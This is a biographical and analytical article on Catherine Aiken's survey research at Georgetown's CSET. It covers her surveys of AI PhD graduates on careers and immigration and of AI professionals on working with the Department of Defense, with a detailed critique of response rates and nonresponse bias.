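# Catherine Aiken: survey research and data science at Georgetown's CSET

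## Political science training and the move to CSET, 2011 to 2019

Catherine Aiken is a political scientist who works on artificial intelligence policy. She is Director of Data Science and Research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. She joined in 2019 as its survey specialist and was director by January 2022. She had the same title on CSET's staff list in July 2026. She and her deputy, Ronnie Kinoshita, wrote *Creating ATLAS*, a September 2026 CSET report on ways to connect scientific publications with patents.

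Other writers cite Aiken mainly for two surveys that she designed and led. In one, CSET asked recent AI PhD graduates of leading US universities about their careers and immigration plans. In the other, it asked AI professionals in US industry how they viewed projects funded by the US Department of Defense (DOD). Arguments over whether the United States can keep its AI talent, or whether its engineers will help its military, depend on what those people want, and a survey is the direct way to find out.

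Aiken's 2019 curriculum vitae lists a BA in political science from the University of Rochester (2011) and a PhD in government and politics from the University of Maryland, College Park (2019). She was a graduate assistant in the Maryland department from August 2013 to January 2019 and assisted on courses in American government, comparative politics, political philosophy and international ethics. From 2016 she also taught her own courses as a lecturer, including "The Fringe in American Politics" and "Qualitative Research Methods in Terrorism". For two of those years she was associate director of the university's International Studies programme for undergraduates. In 2017 Maryland gave her a teaching award and her department named her an outstanding graduate student.

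She held three research posts in 2015 and 2016, all on conflict. From May to September 2015 she worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on Assessing Revolutionary and Insurgent Strategies, a project that studies how insurgencies organise and fight. She then spent just over a year as a graduate researcher on two projects at once. The International Crisis Behavior Project, at Maryland, compiles data on crises between states. The Cross-Domain Deterrence Project, at the University of California, San Diego, dealt with threats and responses that involve different kinds of power, as when a state answers a cyberattack with economic sanctions. According to her CSET staff biography, she also taught at the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, a research centre at Maryland.

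None of this amounts to a qualification in survey methodology, a separate discipline with its own graduate programme at Maryland. Aiken came to surveys as many political scientists do, through research on voters and activists. In 2015 and 2016 she gave conference papers on ideology and support for the radical right in Europe, a subject that political scientists usually study with survey data. By 2019 she and Kanisha Bond had a paper under review on how citizens perceive parties and movements. The clearest evidence of survey work is in her dissertation, the last part of which relies on survey data from the United States. Running a survey, however, also involves deciding whom to invite, wording the questions and persuading people to reply, and the first surveys that Aiken's biography credits her with leading are those she ran at CSET.

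### The dissertation on the democratic fringe

In *The Democratic Fringe*, Aiken (2019) asked what happens outside mainstream politics in established democracies, and to what effect. Her adviser was the political scientist Vladimir Tismaneanu. She defined the democratic fringe as a "political movement industry", borrowing "industry" from the sociology of social movements, where it means all the organisations that pursue a broadly similar goal, much as firms in one industry sell similar goods. Organisations in the democratic fringe seek to disrupt and expand the political system. The definition depends on a group's stance towards the existing system and does not tie the fringe to the left or the right.

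Aiken first studied the organisations, building an original dataset of more than 200 fringe groups in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. She concluded that they were "party movement organizations", a term for groups that do not fit neatly as either a political party or a social movement. Her 2016 essay on American minor parties was titled "Party or Movement?". She found that the groups shared a drive to disrupt. No ready-made list of them existed, so she had to decide what counted as a fringe group and then find the groups, a problem she would meet again at CSET.

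Aiken interviewed participants to learn why they joined, which a dataset of organisations cannot explain. She found that "fringe consciousness" motivated their involvement. A person with fringe consciousness identifies with fringe, independent or alternative politics, out of both disaffection with the political status quo and a belief that politics needs significant change from the outside. Disaffection alone is not enough, since plenty of people dislike the state of politics but still expect the established parties to fix it. Interviews of this kind are good at showing how members understand their own reasons, but weaker at showing whether the same outlook is common among people who never joined anything, because those people are not interviewed.

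Aiken then turned to the wider public, using US survey data. Politically engaged people were more likely to consider taking part in fringe politics, and the link was strongest for online activism and protest. This result is at odds with the idea that fringe politics attracts people who have given up on politics. But people who consider participating may never do so, and a survey that records activism and openness to fringe politics at the same time can't easily show which came first. Activism might make people more open to fringe politics, but an interest in outsider politics might also lead them to protest.

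In her Maryland graduate profile, *Aiken, Catherine Kane*, Aiken describes this last part as a study of whether fringe ideas and groups could appeal to the wider electorate and produce political change. She concluded overall that the fringe gives people a meaningful place to engage in politics and is an important part of democratic life. She presented parts of the work at the American Political Science Association's meeting in 2018 and at a Washington workshop in January 2019, and graduated that May. The subject had no connection with AI, but the methods were more relevant to her later work at CSET, since she had to identify the members of a population for which no list existed, question them and analyse survey responses.

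### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET was new when Aiken arrived. Its founding money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The funder recommended a grant of $55 million over five years in January 2019, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny explained that governments wanted far more analysis of AI and security than anyone was producing. CSET was to provide it on a nonpartisan basis, starting with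 AI and later moving to other technologies.

Open Philanthropy filed its grant to CSET under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and argued that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may feed an arms race. It also worried that a centre like CSET could draw attention to AI too early and lead to premature regulation. In January 2021 it gave CSET another $8 million, and in August another $38.92 million over three years. CSET has also received money for particular projects, including Google.org's ongoing support for Project ATLAS, the data programme behind Aiken's 2026 report.

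From the start, CSET meant to base its arguments on data. The founding team included a director of data science, Dewey Murdick, who had earlier led data and analytics work at the Department of Homeland Security and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. CSET's *Reports* names talent, data and computing power as the foundations of AI that the centre studies. Existing records such as publications and patents show who is doing research, on what and where, but they are much less useful for finding out which job offers a researcher would turn down or why somebody might leave the country.

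As CSET's survey specialist, Aiken designed and led all of its surveys and other human-subjects research, meaning studies that collect information from living people, including through interviews. CSET's *Ronnie Kinoshita* describes the duties of a later holder of the job in the same words, and by July 2026 Kelly Beavan held the post.

### How a survey can mislead

A survey starts from a target population, the people whose views the researcher wants to know. The researcher draws the people to invite from a list called the sampling frame. Groves and Couper (2002), in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, say the frame must include the full target population and that everyone on it must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A household survey can come close to this with a good address file. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so anyone surveying them must first build one,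 and people missing from it have no chance to answer, however high the response rate.

The response rate is the share of people invited to take a survey who answer it. If 1,000 people are invited and 300 answer, the rate is 30 percent. In its *Standard Definitions*, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the field's professional body, treats calculating the rate as a critical first step, but holds that the rate alone cannot establish whether nonresponse has caused error, or how much. Readers nevertheless often judge the whole survey by this figure.

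The reason lies in a short formula. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not on the matter being measured. For an average, in the simple case where everyone has the same chance of selection:

bias of the respondents' average = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

If p is the response rate, R the respondents' average and N the nonrespondents' average, then the average for everyone invited is pR + (1 − p)N. The researcher has only R, which differs from that average by (1 − p)(R − N). This bias is zero if everyone replies or if respondents and nonrespondents have the same average.

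Groves and Couper illustrate this with invented figures for a household's spending on clothes over three months. Respondents report $201 on average in every case.

| Response rate | Nonrespondents' average | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $228 | −$1.35 |
| 95% | $501 | −$15.00 |
| 60% | $228 | −$10.80 |
| 60% | $501 | −$120.00 |

In the last row, the true average for the whole sample is $321, and the survey's estimate is 37 percent below it. In the two middle rows, a survey with a 95 percent response rate has a larger error than one with a 60 percent response rate, because its few nonrespondents are so unlike everyone else.

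The same arithmetic works for percentages, which opinion surveys usually report. Suppose that 30 percent of those invited reply, and 60 percent of them say yes to some question. If only 40 percent of the others would have said yes, the bias is 0.7 × 20, or 14 percentage points, and the true figure is 46 percent, so the survey shows a majority when only a minority would say yes. With no information about the 70 percent who didn't reply, the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 88 percent. Real cases are almost never that extreme, but the range shows how much a reader takes on trust when a survey with a low response rate reports a single number.

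The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies in which response rates and measured bias had very little correlation. It also describes two versions of a survey, one that used the Pew Research Center's usual method and had a 25 percent response rate, and one that used a more rigorous method and reached 50 percent. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points in the other seven.

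People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates overestimate how many people volunteer. Researchers usually correct for uneven response by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. That doesn't work here because volunteers are more likely to respond even among people of the same age and sex. A survey about AI policy could be biased in the same way if people with strong opinions on the subject were more likely to reply, and weighting by nationality or employer would not correct the bias.

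Researchers can check for nonresponse bias by comparing respondents with nonrespondents on whatever the sampling frame records about both, or by asking a sample of nonrespondents a few key questions. US government statistical standards, which FCSM's *Nonresponse Bias Subcommittee* summarises, require an analysis of nonresponse bias for any federal survey with a response rate below 80 percent. The rule does not bind a university centre such as CSET, but it gives an idea of the response rate at which official statisticians begin to worry.

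Nonresponse can distort comparisons between groups, such as citizens and foreign nationals. Groves and Couper show that the errors in two groups' figures cancel when a researcher subtracts one from the other if both groups have the same response rate and nonrespondents differ from respondents by the same amount in each. If the response rates differ, a large error can remain in the comparison even when the gap between respondents and nonrespondents is the same in both groups.

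People may also answer a question differently when it describes the same thing in other words. A survey experiment tests for this by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question, perhaps changing only the name of the organisation that would pay for a project. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce points to the wording. According to the Pew Research Center, such experiments are valuable because they help explain why people express the opinions they do. The comparison is sound for those who answered, but people who ignored the invitation might have reacted differently to the change.

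## The survey of AI PhD graduates on careers and immigration, 2019 to 2020

Aiken ran the survey of AI PhD graduates from November 2019 to January 2020 and wrote up the results with two CSET colleagues, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot. *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, published in June 2020, reported the answers about work. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* followed in September and covered migration.

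Zwetsloot brought knowledge of the policy debate. He was a research fellow and founding team member at CSET who had studied political science and international relations and worked at OpenAI. He had launched CSET's research on the AI workforce, according to CSIS (2021), the Washington think tank that recruited him that October. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical expertise in government offices and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* names him as Horizon's executive director.

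Dunham's MIT doctorate dealt with measurement problems in political science, and he had developed survey methods at the university's Political Experiments Research Lab, according to CSET's *James Dunham*. He was a data scientist at CSET in January 2022 and later a natural language processing engineer, a post he has since left.

### Finding the graduates

To build its sampling frame, the CSET team collected dissertations from the top 20 universities in *U.S. News & World Report*'s 2018 ranking of AI programmes, selecting those that contained any of 100 keywords common in AI research. After removing false matches by hand, they had nearly 3,500 people with an AI-relevant dissertation from 2014 to 2018. They found 2,325 email addresses by searching public profiles, including some for people who had graduated before 2014 or in 2019. About a third of the graduates on the list therefore could not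 be surveyed.

The team first tested the questionnaire in November on 150 randomly chosen people, got a 7 percent response rate and dropped two questions. The main mailing in December had a response rate of 11 percent. A final mailing in January, to 109 people whose first address had failed, had a response rate of 14 percent. In all, 254 people completed the survey, 11 percent of those invited. They took 18 minutes on average to answer 40 to 45 questions. Aiken and colleagues excluded another 39 people who answered only some of the questions, after checking that including them would not have changed the results.

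The survey's 254 responses give a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points. Nonresponse bias could add to this error, since almost nine in ten of those invited did not complete the survey. To check for such bias, the team compared respondents with CSET's full dataset of AI PhDs from the same programmes and found them broadly similar in year of graduation, country of undergraduate study and country of work. US citizens made up 58 percent of respondents, compared with 55 percent of all US science and engineering PhDs.

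The respondents were much less representative by sector of employment. Of those who answered, 54 percent worked in academia and 38 percent in the private sector, compared with 34 and 60 percent in an earlier CSET study of graduates' CVs. Academics may be more willing to answer surveys, and universities often publish their email addresses. Because respondents tended to favour the sector they already worked in, the survey probably overstates the appeal of universities and understates that of companies.

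CSET later analyzed a question that the two briefs had left out because fewer people answered it. The survey had asked a random half of respondents to rank five resources that a country needs to build its AI talent. Overall, 77 percent put a strong university and research ecosystem first or second, but academics and private-sector respondents differed on other resources. More than 75 percent of academics put government research funding in their top three, compared with 50 percent of private-sector respondents. For a strong private sector, 46 percent of academics and 71 percent of private-sector respondents did so.

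The survey also had trouble reaching graduates working in China, a serious gap in a survey about who leaves the United States and why. Aiken and colleagues report that 17 percent of the graduates without a known email address worked there, compared with 1 percent of those with one. If the 17 percent applies to the roughly 1,200 people missing from the mailing, about 200 graduates working in China could not have answered, and only about 20 could.

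### What they wanted from a job

Respondents said how likely they were to consider a job in each sector, and could choose as many sectors as they liked. Seventy-five percent were likely to consider academia, 68 percent large companies, 44 percent small companies, 34 percent non-profits and 31 percent government. These figures include people who were only "somewhat" likely, so they are weak evidence of how many would apply.

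Between 64 and 70 percent of respondents called each of four job qualities extremely important: opportunities for growth, good colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. About half said the same of location, salary and social impact. But 63 percent put location among their top five considerations when explaining where they went to work after their PhD. Location seems to have mattered more in their actual decisions than in their ratings of what makes a job attractive.

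Each respondent then rated a typical job in two randomly chosen sectors, so the scores for government come from 101 people. Government came last on growth, colleagues and research freedom, three of the four qualities respondents cared about most. They also found its pay unattractive, though they rated pay at non-profits lower. Government's best score was for social impact, and it scored higher than small companies and non-profits on access to data and computing power.

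Zwetsloot told Federal News Network that only 19 percent of these graduates had ever talked to anyone about a government job, and that the survey might have been the first time many of them had thought about one. He also thought they were wrong to expect poor colleagues in government. The ratings therefore mostly measure government's reputation among people who have never worked for it. They can't show whether more recruiting would help. Agencies may have neglected these graduates, but they may also have had few suitable jobs or expected to be turned down.

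Zwetsloot called the result "a bit of a mixed story", because 30 percent might be plenty to fill the government's needs. Thirty percent of the 3,500 graduates on CSET's list would be about 1,000 people. In the same interview, Aiken pointed out that 37 percent of the US citizens would consider government and that citizens cared more about social impact. She suggested that agencies emphasize social impact more when they recruit.

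In choosing their first job, 61 percent of the 69 international graduates working in the United States gave weight to salary, compared with 41 percent of the 146 US citizens. Immigration concerns mattered to 44 percent of the international graduates and none of the citizens. Only 12 percent of the international graduates mentioned being near family and friends, compared with 43 percent of the citizens.

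### Immigration, and the 43 who worked abroad

The immigration brief splits the 254 respondents into much smaller groups. The last column below converts its main percentages into approximate numbers of people.

| Finding | Share | Base | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens working in the US who had significant difficulties with its immigration system | 60% | 69 | 41 |
| Non-citizens working in other countries who had such difficulties there | 12% | 24 | 3 |
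| Temporary residents in the US who planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship | 74% | 50 | 37 |
| Those who left the US and called jobs abroad extremely relevant | 60% | 43 | 26 |
| Those who left and called family obligations abroad extremely relevant | 57% | 43 | 25 |
| Those who left and called the US immigration system extremely relevant | 33% | 43 | 14 |

The difference between 60 and 12 percent is too large to attribute to chance, even though the 12 percent represents three people. Its cause is less clear. The graduates in the United States had usually gone through several visa stages, and 84 percent had at some point held Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work for a limited time after their degree. Most of those in other countries had arrived recently and may have had less time to encounter problems.

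Of the roughly 41 people who reported problems and were still in the United States when they answered, 77 or 78 percent (the brief gives both figures) said the problems made them more likely to leave. But most temporary residents planned to settle. Non-citizens who stayed were more likely than those who left to name immigration as a consideration in their first job choice, which makes sense if people who want to stay look for an employer who will sponsor a visa.

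Only the 43 respondents working abroad could say why they had left. Of these, 33 percent called the immigration system extremely relevant, but even if the 43 were a random sample of everyone who left, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 47 percent. The brief's finding that jobs mattered slightly more than family depends on the answers of one or two people. The evidence that both mattered more often than immigration is stronger, because answers to an open question showed the same pattern. When the survey asked people why they had left, before showing them any list of reasons, half mentioned family, 35 percent research opportunities abroad, and 23 percent immigration.

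The group of 43 also includes 11 Americans, since 135 of the 146 US citizens in the sample worked in the United States. These 11 needed no visa to stay, though a foreign spouse might have. If none of them chose the immigration system as a reason, 14 of the remaining 32 did, or 44 percent. That number is more useful to a policymaker who wants to know how many foreign graduates visa reform might keep, although it is even less precise. The people who had gone to China, most of whom the survey could not reach, might have given different reasons.

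Aiken told Federal News Network that more than 95 percent of those surveyed wanted to work in the United States. The brief instead reports that nearly all respondents either already worked there or planned to return at some point. Of those abroad, 95 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to move to the United States during their career. The survey asked only a random half of respondents that question, so the figure comes from about 20 people, and "somewhat likely" is weaker than wanting to go. Eighty-six percent of respondents ruled out ever moving to China, but 71 percent of the 21 born there thought they were at least somewhat likely to return.

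### A survey of conference authors

Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, asked similar questions of a wider group. In September and October 2019 they invited 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and 524 answered, a response rate of 17 percent. These researchers lived in at least 27 countries and did not need to have studied in the United States. Zwetsloot worked on both surveys, and Aiken and Dunham gave feedback on *Skilled and Mobile*.

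The conference authors also put work first. When considering a move abroad, 91 percent cared about professional opportunities, 60 percent about personal relations in the destination country and 47 percent about how easy it was to immigrate. Only 24 percent gave immigration difficulties where they lived as a factor, but this average includes citizens. Among US residents with a foreign undergraduate degree, the figure was 40 percent. Of all US residents surveyed, 69 percent saw visa problems as a serious obstacle to good AI research in the country, compared with 44 percent in the United Kingdom and 29 percent in Canada. The 69 percent is not directly comparable with CSET's 60 percent, because this question asked about research in the country, not the respondent's own experience.

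The surveys differ on how settled researchers in the United States were. Most of CSET's respondents there put their chance of moving abroad within three years at 20 percent or less. In the conference survey, only 37 percent of US residents put their chance of moving to any given country in that time at 25 percent or less. The conference authors included students and people trained elsewhere, who may have had weaker ties to the United States.

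Zwetsloot and colleagues also collected information on 446 people who had not responded, so they could check directly for nonresponse bias. Academics were again more likely to respond, as were researchers with a lower h-index, which measures how much a person has published and how often others cite that work. The two surveys' agreement on the importance of professional opportunities is encouraging, but both may have missed the same kind of industry researcher.

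### Where AI PhDs go now

The CSET answers describe the job market of seven years ago. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that 62.75 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 went into industry, 31.59 percent into academia and less than 5 percent into government. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) gives a higher private-sector share, 70 percent in 2023. Both industry shares are much closer to the 60 percent in CSET's study of CVs than to the 38 percent among Aiken's respondents, which is another sign that her sample had too many academics.

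Most new graduates still begin their careers in the United States. In the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, which covers all computing fields, 92.9 percent of 2025 graduates of US universities whose location was known took a first job in the country. But departments did not know where 621 of the 2,093 graduates had gone, and those who move abroad may be harder to trace. Even if all 621 had left, 65 percent of all graduates would have stayed. Government hired 44 of the 1,515 whose type of employment was known, or 2.9 percent, compared with the 31 percent who had told CSET that they would consider working there.

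Established researchers have mostly stayed too. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 NeurIPS authors who had earned their first degree in China and were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, had founded Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer. Tracking public careers avoids nonresponse, but it can't show why people stayed.

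The evidence on new arrivals is less reassuring for the United States. Between the NeurIPS conferences of 2019 and 2022, the share of sampled authors working at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the United States is finding it harder to attract top talent. Even so, international applications to doctoral programs rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025 at the departments that the Computing Research Association follows over time. New computer science enrolments, foreign and domestic together, were lower in 2025 than at their 2021 peak. *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how the rules for student visas are also changing.

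China also depends less than it did on people trained abroad. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces researchers for its most advanced models who have never studied, worked or published in another country. Aiken's survey found its participants through American dissertations, a method that would miss these researchers.

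## The survey of AI professionals on working with the Department of Defense, 2020

In 2017 DOD launched Project Maven, a programme to develop software that finds and classifies objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. The following year thousands of Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that the company should stay out of the business of war, and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and said it "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems". Journalists wrote of a rift between Silicon Valley and Washington. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on DOD.

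Thousands of signatures showed that many people objected, but not what everyone else thought, at Google or elsewhere. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked whether the protesters represented AI workers in general. The existing evidence was thin and contradictory. In a 2016 study of a small group of technology and security policy professionals, nearly 80 percent called collaboration between the two communities poor or very poor. In a later BuzzFeed News survey, 59 percent of technology workers agreed that technology companies should work with the government on military projects, though BuzzFeed published little about how it had chosen the respondents.

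Aiken wrote the CSET report with Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page. Its title quotes two respondents. One gave "cool projects" as the most convincing reason to work on a DOD contract, and the other gave the "murderous" war machine as the most convincing reason not to. Aiken and her co-authors warn that the quotations show two extremes of opinion and are not their main findings. Few respondents held views close to either extreme.

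### Four thousand invitations

The team first refined the questions with two focus groups, one of six people in San Francisco in November 2019 and one of nine in Boston that December. To build the sampling frame, they searched LinkedIn for people who listed at least one of seven skills, such as machine learning or computer vision. They kept the six metropolitan areas with the most such people: San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Boston, Washington and Los Angeles. In those areas, they picked the companies with the highest concentration of AI-skilled staff in each of three size brackets and randomly selected employees from them.

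This frame covered the industry workers who had been scarce in the PhD survey, but a skill listed on LinkedIn is a looser criterion than a dissertation. In pilot versions of the survey, only 81 percent of these "AI professionals" said their job involved AI research or development. The frame also left out growing centres such as Austin and Chicago, and Aiken and her co-authors make no claim about workers outside the six areas.

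Between March and May 2020, the team emailed about 4,000 people and got 160 responses, a response rate of 4 percent, compared with 11 percent in the PhD survey. The 160 include people who stopped partway; without them the rate is 3 percent. Many of those invited had just started working from home because of the pandemic. To get more responses, the team cut the main survey to five questions and made another 20 optional, so many of the published results come from about 70 people.

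### Attitudes, reasons and trust

The main question was whether people felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with DOD funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and under a quarter negative. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. According to a CSET commentary on the survey, only 7 percent were extremely negative. That is about six of the 90 people who were given that option.

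CSET summed this up as most AI professionals being "positive or neutral", though most were also negative or neutral. What the neutral group would do if offered a particular project matters a lot, but the general question doesn't show it.

People were more positive about working with DOD if they had worked for an employer with DOD contracts, knew more about DOD or trusted the government. Company size made no significant difference. Neither did working on the East or West Coast, which does not fit the idea that hostility to DOD is specific to California. Most respondents were not very familiar with DOD, and CSET took this in its commentary as a sign that DOD should communicate better. That would help only if learning about DOD makes people like it. People who already like DOD may also be more inclined to read about it or take a job with a defence contractor. Aiken told FedScoop, a news site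 covering government technology, that the link was significant but not causal.

The survey asked for reasons twice, first in an open question and then with a list. In the open question, about 65 percent of respondents named the chance to do good, most often for their country, and 40 percent named research and funding. From the list, they most often chose interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources, and just under half chose civic duty. Aiken and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that the list had no option for advancing science, which some people had counted as doing good. The other is that people may think first of doing good but find the other benefits more compelling when reminded of them.

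In an open question about reasons not to work with the Department of Defense (DOD), 59 percent mentioned harm, some in general terms and others citing autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The next most common reasons were publishing restrictions, paperwork and loss of control over the research. Among the reasons listed in a separate question, discomfort with how DOD might use the work ranked first. Respondents with a positive view of DOD projects worried more about under-resourced projects and security clearances than those with a negative view. Only 34 respondents were positive and 17 negative, so only large differences between the groups mean much.

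When asked what would make them more willing, both positive and negative respondents most often chose a global benefit such as humanitarian relief. A growing foreign threat to the United States would make 40 percent of the positive respondents more willing, but only 9 percent of the negative ones, about three people out of 33. Warnings about foreign adversaries, a common argument for cooperation, seem to persuade mainly people who already favour it. Administrative or non-combat work appealed much more to the negative respondents, 45 percent of whom said it would make them more willing.

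DOD adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, shortly before the survey. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed its Joint AI Center, suggested that Project Maven might have gone differently if the principles had existed three years earlier. The survey gives this idea only modest support. Two-thirds of respondents had not heard of the principles. After receiving a link to them, more than half of the 72 who answered said the principles made no difference to their willingness to work with DOD, and nearly all the rest said they were now more willing. Showing the principles to a random half of respondents before asking everyone about their willingness would have been a better test, because it is easy to agree that good principles make one more willing.

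More than 75 percent of respondents trusted academia to develop AI in the public interest, and a similar share trusted their own employer. Only a minority trusted US technology companies in general, although most respondents worked for large ones. Only a minority trusted the US government and military, which ranked below the European Union and other international bodies. The Chinese government ranked last. By contrast, Americans as a whole trusted the US military more than anyone except university researchers in a 2018 survey.

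### Five contracts

The survey experiment replaced the general question with a concrete one. Each respondent read one of five short, randomly assigned descriptions of a DOD contract that their company was considering bidding on.

| Contract | What the AI would do | Stated purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| US humanitarian | Help predict extreme weather | US disaster relief | 21 |
| Global humanitarian | Help predict extreme weather | Global disaster relief, with allies | 26 |
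| US battlefield | Make soldiers more effective through augmented reality headsets | US combat efforts | 19 |
| Global battlefield | Make soldiers more effective through augmented reality headsets | Global security, with allies | 27 |
| Back office | Improve DOD's administration | None given | 25 |

Eighty-six percent were willing to work on the US disaster relief project and 81 percent on the global one, compared with 42 percent for the US battlefield project. Across all five contracts, 64 percent were willing, which implies roughly 55 percent for the back-office and global battlefield groups combined.

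The groups are small, so 86 percent means 18 of 21 people and 42 percent means 8 of 19. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a range on a percentage from a small sample, gives 95 percent intervals of roughly 65 to 95 percent for US disaster relief and 23 to 64 percent for the US battlefield, calculated for this report from CSET's group sizes. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size could be anywhere from modest to very large. Combining the US and global versions makes the result firmer. Average willingness for humanitarian projects was 0.9 points higher than for battlefield projects, a difference significant at the 99 percent level, and 0.6 points higher than for back-office work.

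The two kinds of project differed in subject as well as purpose, since one involved weather forecasting and the other headsets, and some engineers may find one problem more interesting. A headset is also very different from a weapon that selects its own targets, so the 42 percent doesn't measure willingness to work on lethal systems.

Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference between US and global projects. With 40 people in the US groups and 53 in the global ones, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen points. The global battlefield description also replaced "combat efforts" with "global security", so it changed the purpose of the work along with its scope.

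Respondents also chose what they would do if their employer bid on the project. The most common choice overall was expressing interest in it (36 percent), followed by doing nothing (24 percent) and avoiding it (20 percent). In the battlefield groups, the most common choice was avoiding the project. Very few respondents said they would resign, or protest or speak out publicly against the bid. Press coverage of protests therefore misses the most common form of objection, which is quietly asking for another assignment.

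### What a 4 percent response can support

Nonresponse could make the 38 percent figure badly wrong. If only 28 percent of the people who ignored the survey felt positive about DOD projects, the formula from the first section gives a bias of 0.96 × 10, or 9.6 points, and the true figure would be about 28 percent. At this response rate, the true figure depends almost entirely on the nonrespondents' views. The 38 percent could also be too low, if people with a grievance against DOD were more likely to reply.

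Aiken and her co-authors looked for signs of such bias. Respondents closely matched the people invited in location and company size. The team also tried an invitation that didn't mention defence or security, and the response rate hardly changed. People who explained why they declined gave reasons including lack of time and having no opinion on the subject. The team concluded that low response might have more to do with this population than with the topic.

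These checks are reassuring but weak. Each pilot round went to 300 people, so a response rate of 3 or 4 percent yields 9 to 12 answers, too few to compare invitations reliably. Location and company size had no clear link with attitudes in the survey, so a good match on them is little evidence of a match on attitudes. Experience with DOD work, however, was linked to attitudes. Just over half of those who answered the question said they had worked for an organisation with DOD-funded work, but the team could not estimate that share for AI professionals in general. If people who knew they had such experience were more likely to reply, the survey probably overstates support.

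The report says that respondents and nonrespondents may differ in their attitudes, which could skew the results unpredictably. It describes the findings as a first step and not definitive.

FedScoop wrote that the low response rate left many questions unanswered, but also that the survey challenged the story of a rift between the AI industry and DOD. Aiken told the site that a significant part of the industry felt strongly about not working with DOD, though "not enough to merit the narrative". Her description fits the 160 people who answered, but applying it to the whole industry is bold given the low response rate. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) quoted her as saying that the biggest draw was cutting-edge research on complex problems. Respondents' choices from a list support this, but in answer to an open question, more of them had mentioned doing good.

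### Software engineers and machine learning researchers

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, ran a larger survey soon afterwards. Two DOD offices paid for it, according to the study plan for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. James Ryseff and Eric Landree, who led the survey, had commented on a draft of CSET's questionnaire. From December 2020 to April 2021, RAND surveyed software engineers at large Silicon Valley companies and at defence contractors, as well as graduates of leading computer science departments.

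RAND collected 1,178 answers. CSET later compared the two surveys and reported that most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI. They overwhelmingly accepted uses such as disaster relief and supply planning, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. Executive Gov (2022) reported that at least a third of respondents at the three big software companies in the survey were uncomfortable with lethal uses, but that RAND had found no unbridgeable gap between DOD and Silicon Valley.

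RAND's response rate was 1.1 percent. Its sample was seven times the size of CSET's, which reduces random error but not nonresponse bias. If the same sort of person ignores both surveys, the agreement between their results proves little. (The CSET comparison lists 164 responses and a 1.4 percent response rate for CSET's own survey, while the original report lists 160 and 4 percent. The 1.4 is probably a typo for 4.1, since 164 out of 4,000 is 4.1 percent.) CSET also contrasted RAND's questions about comfort, which measure attitudes, with its own about willingness to work. It classed willingness as behaviour, although willingness to join a hypothetical project is only a stated intention.

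Researchers were less willing than engineers to accept military work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported results from a 2019 survey of 524 conference authors. Zwetsloot and others published the same survey's results on migration. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation began working on such weapons.

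They also answered the question behind Aiken's survey more directly than her respondents did. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, and only 9 percent opposed it. This suggests that the protesters spoke for most AI researchers, or at least for most of those who publish at the two leading conferences.

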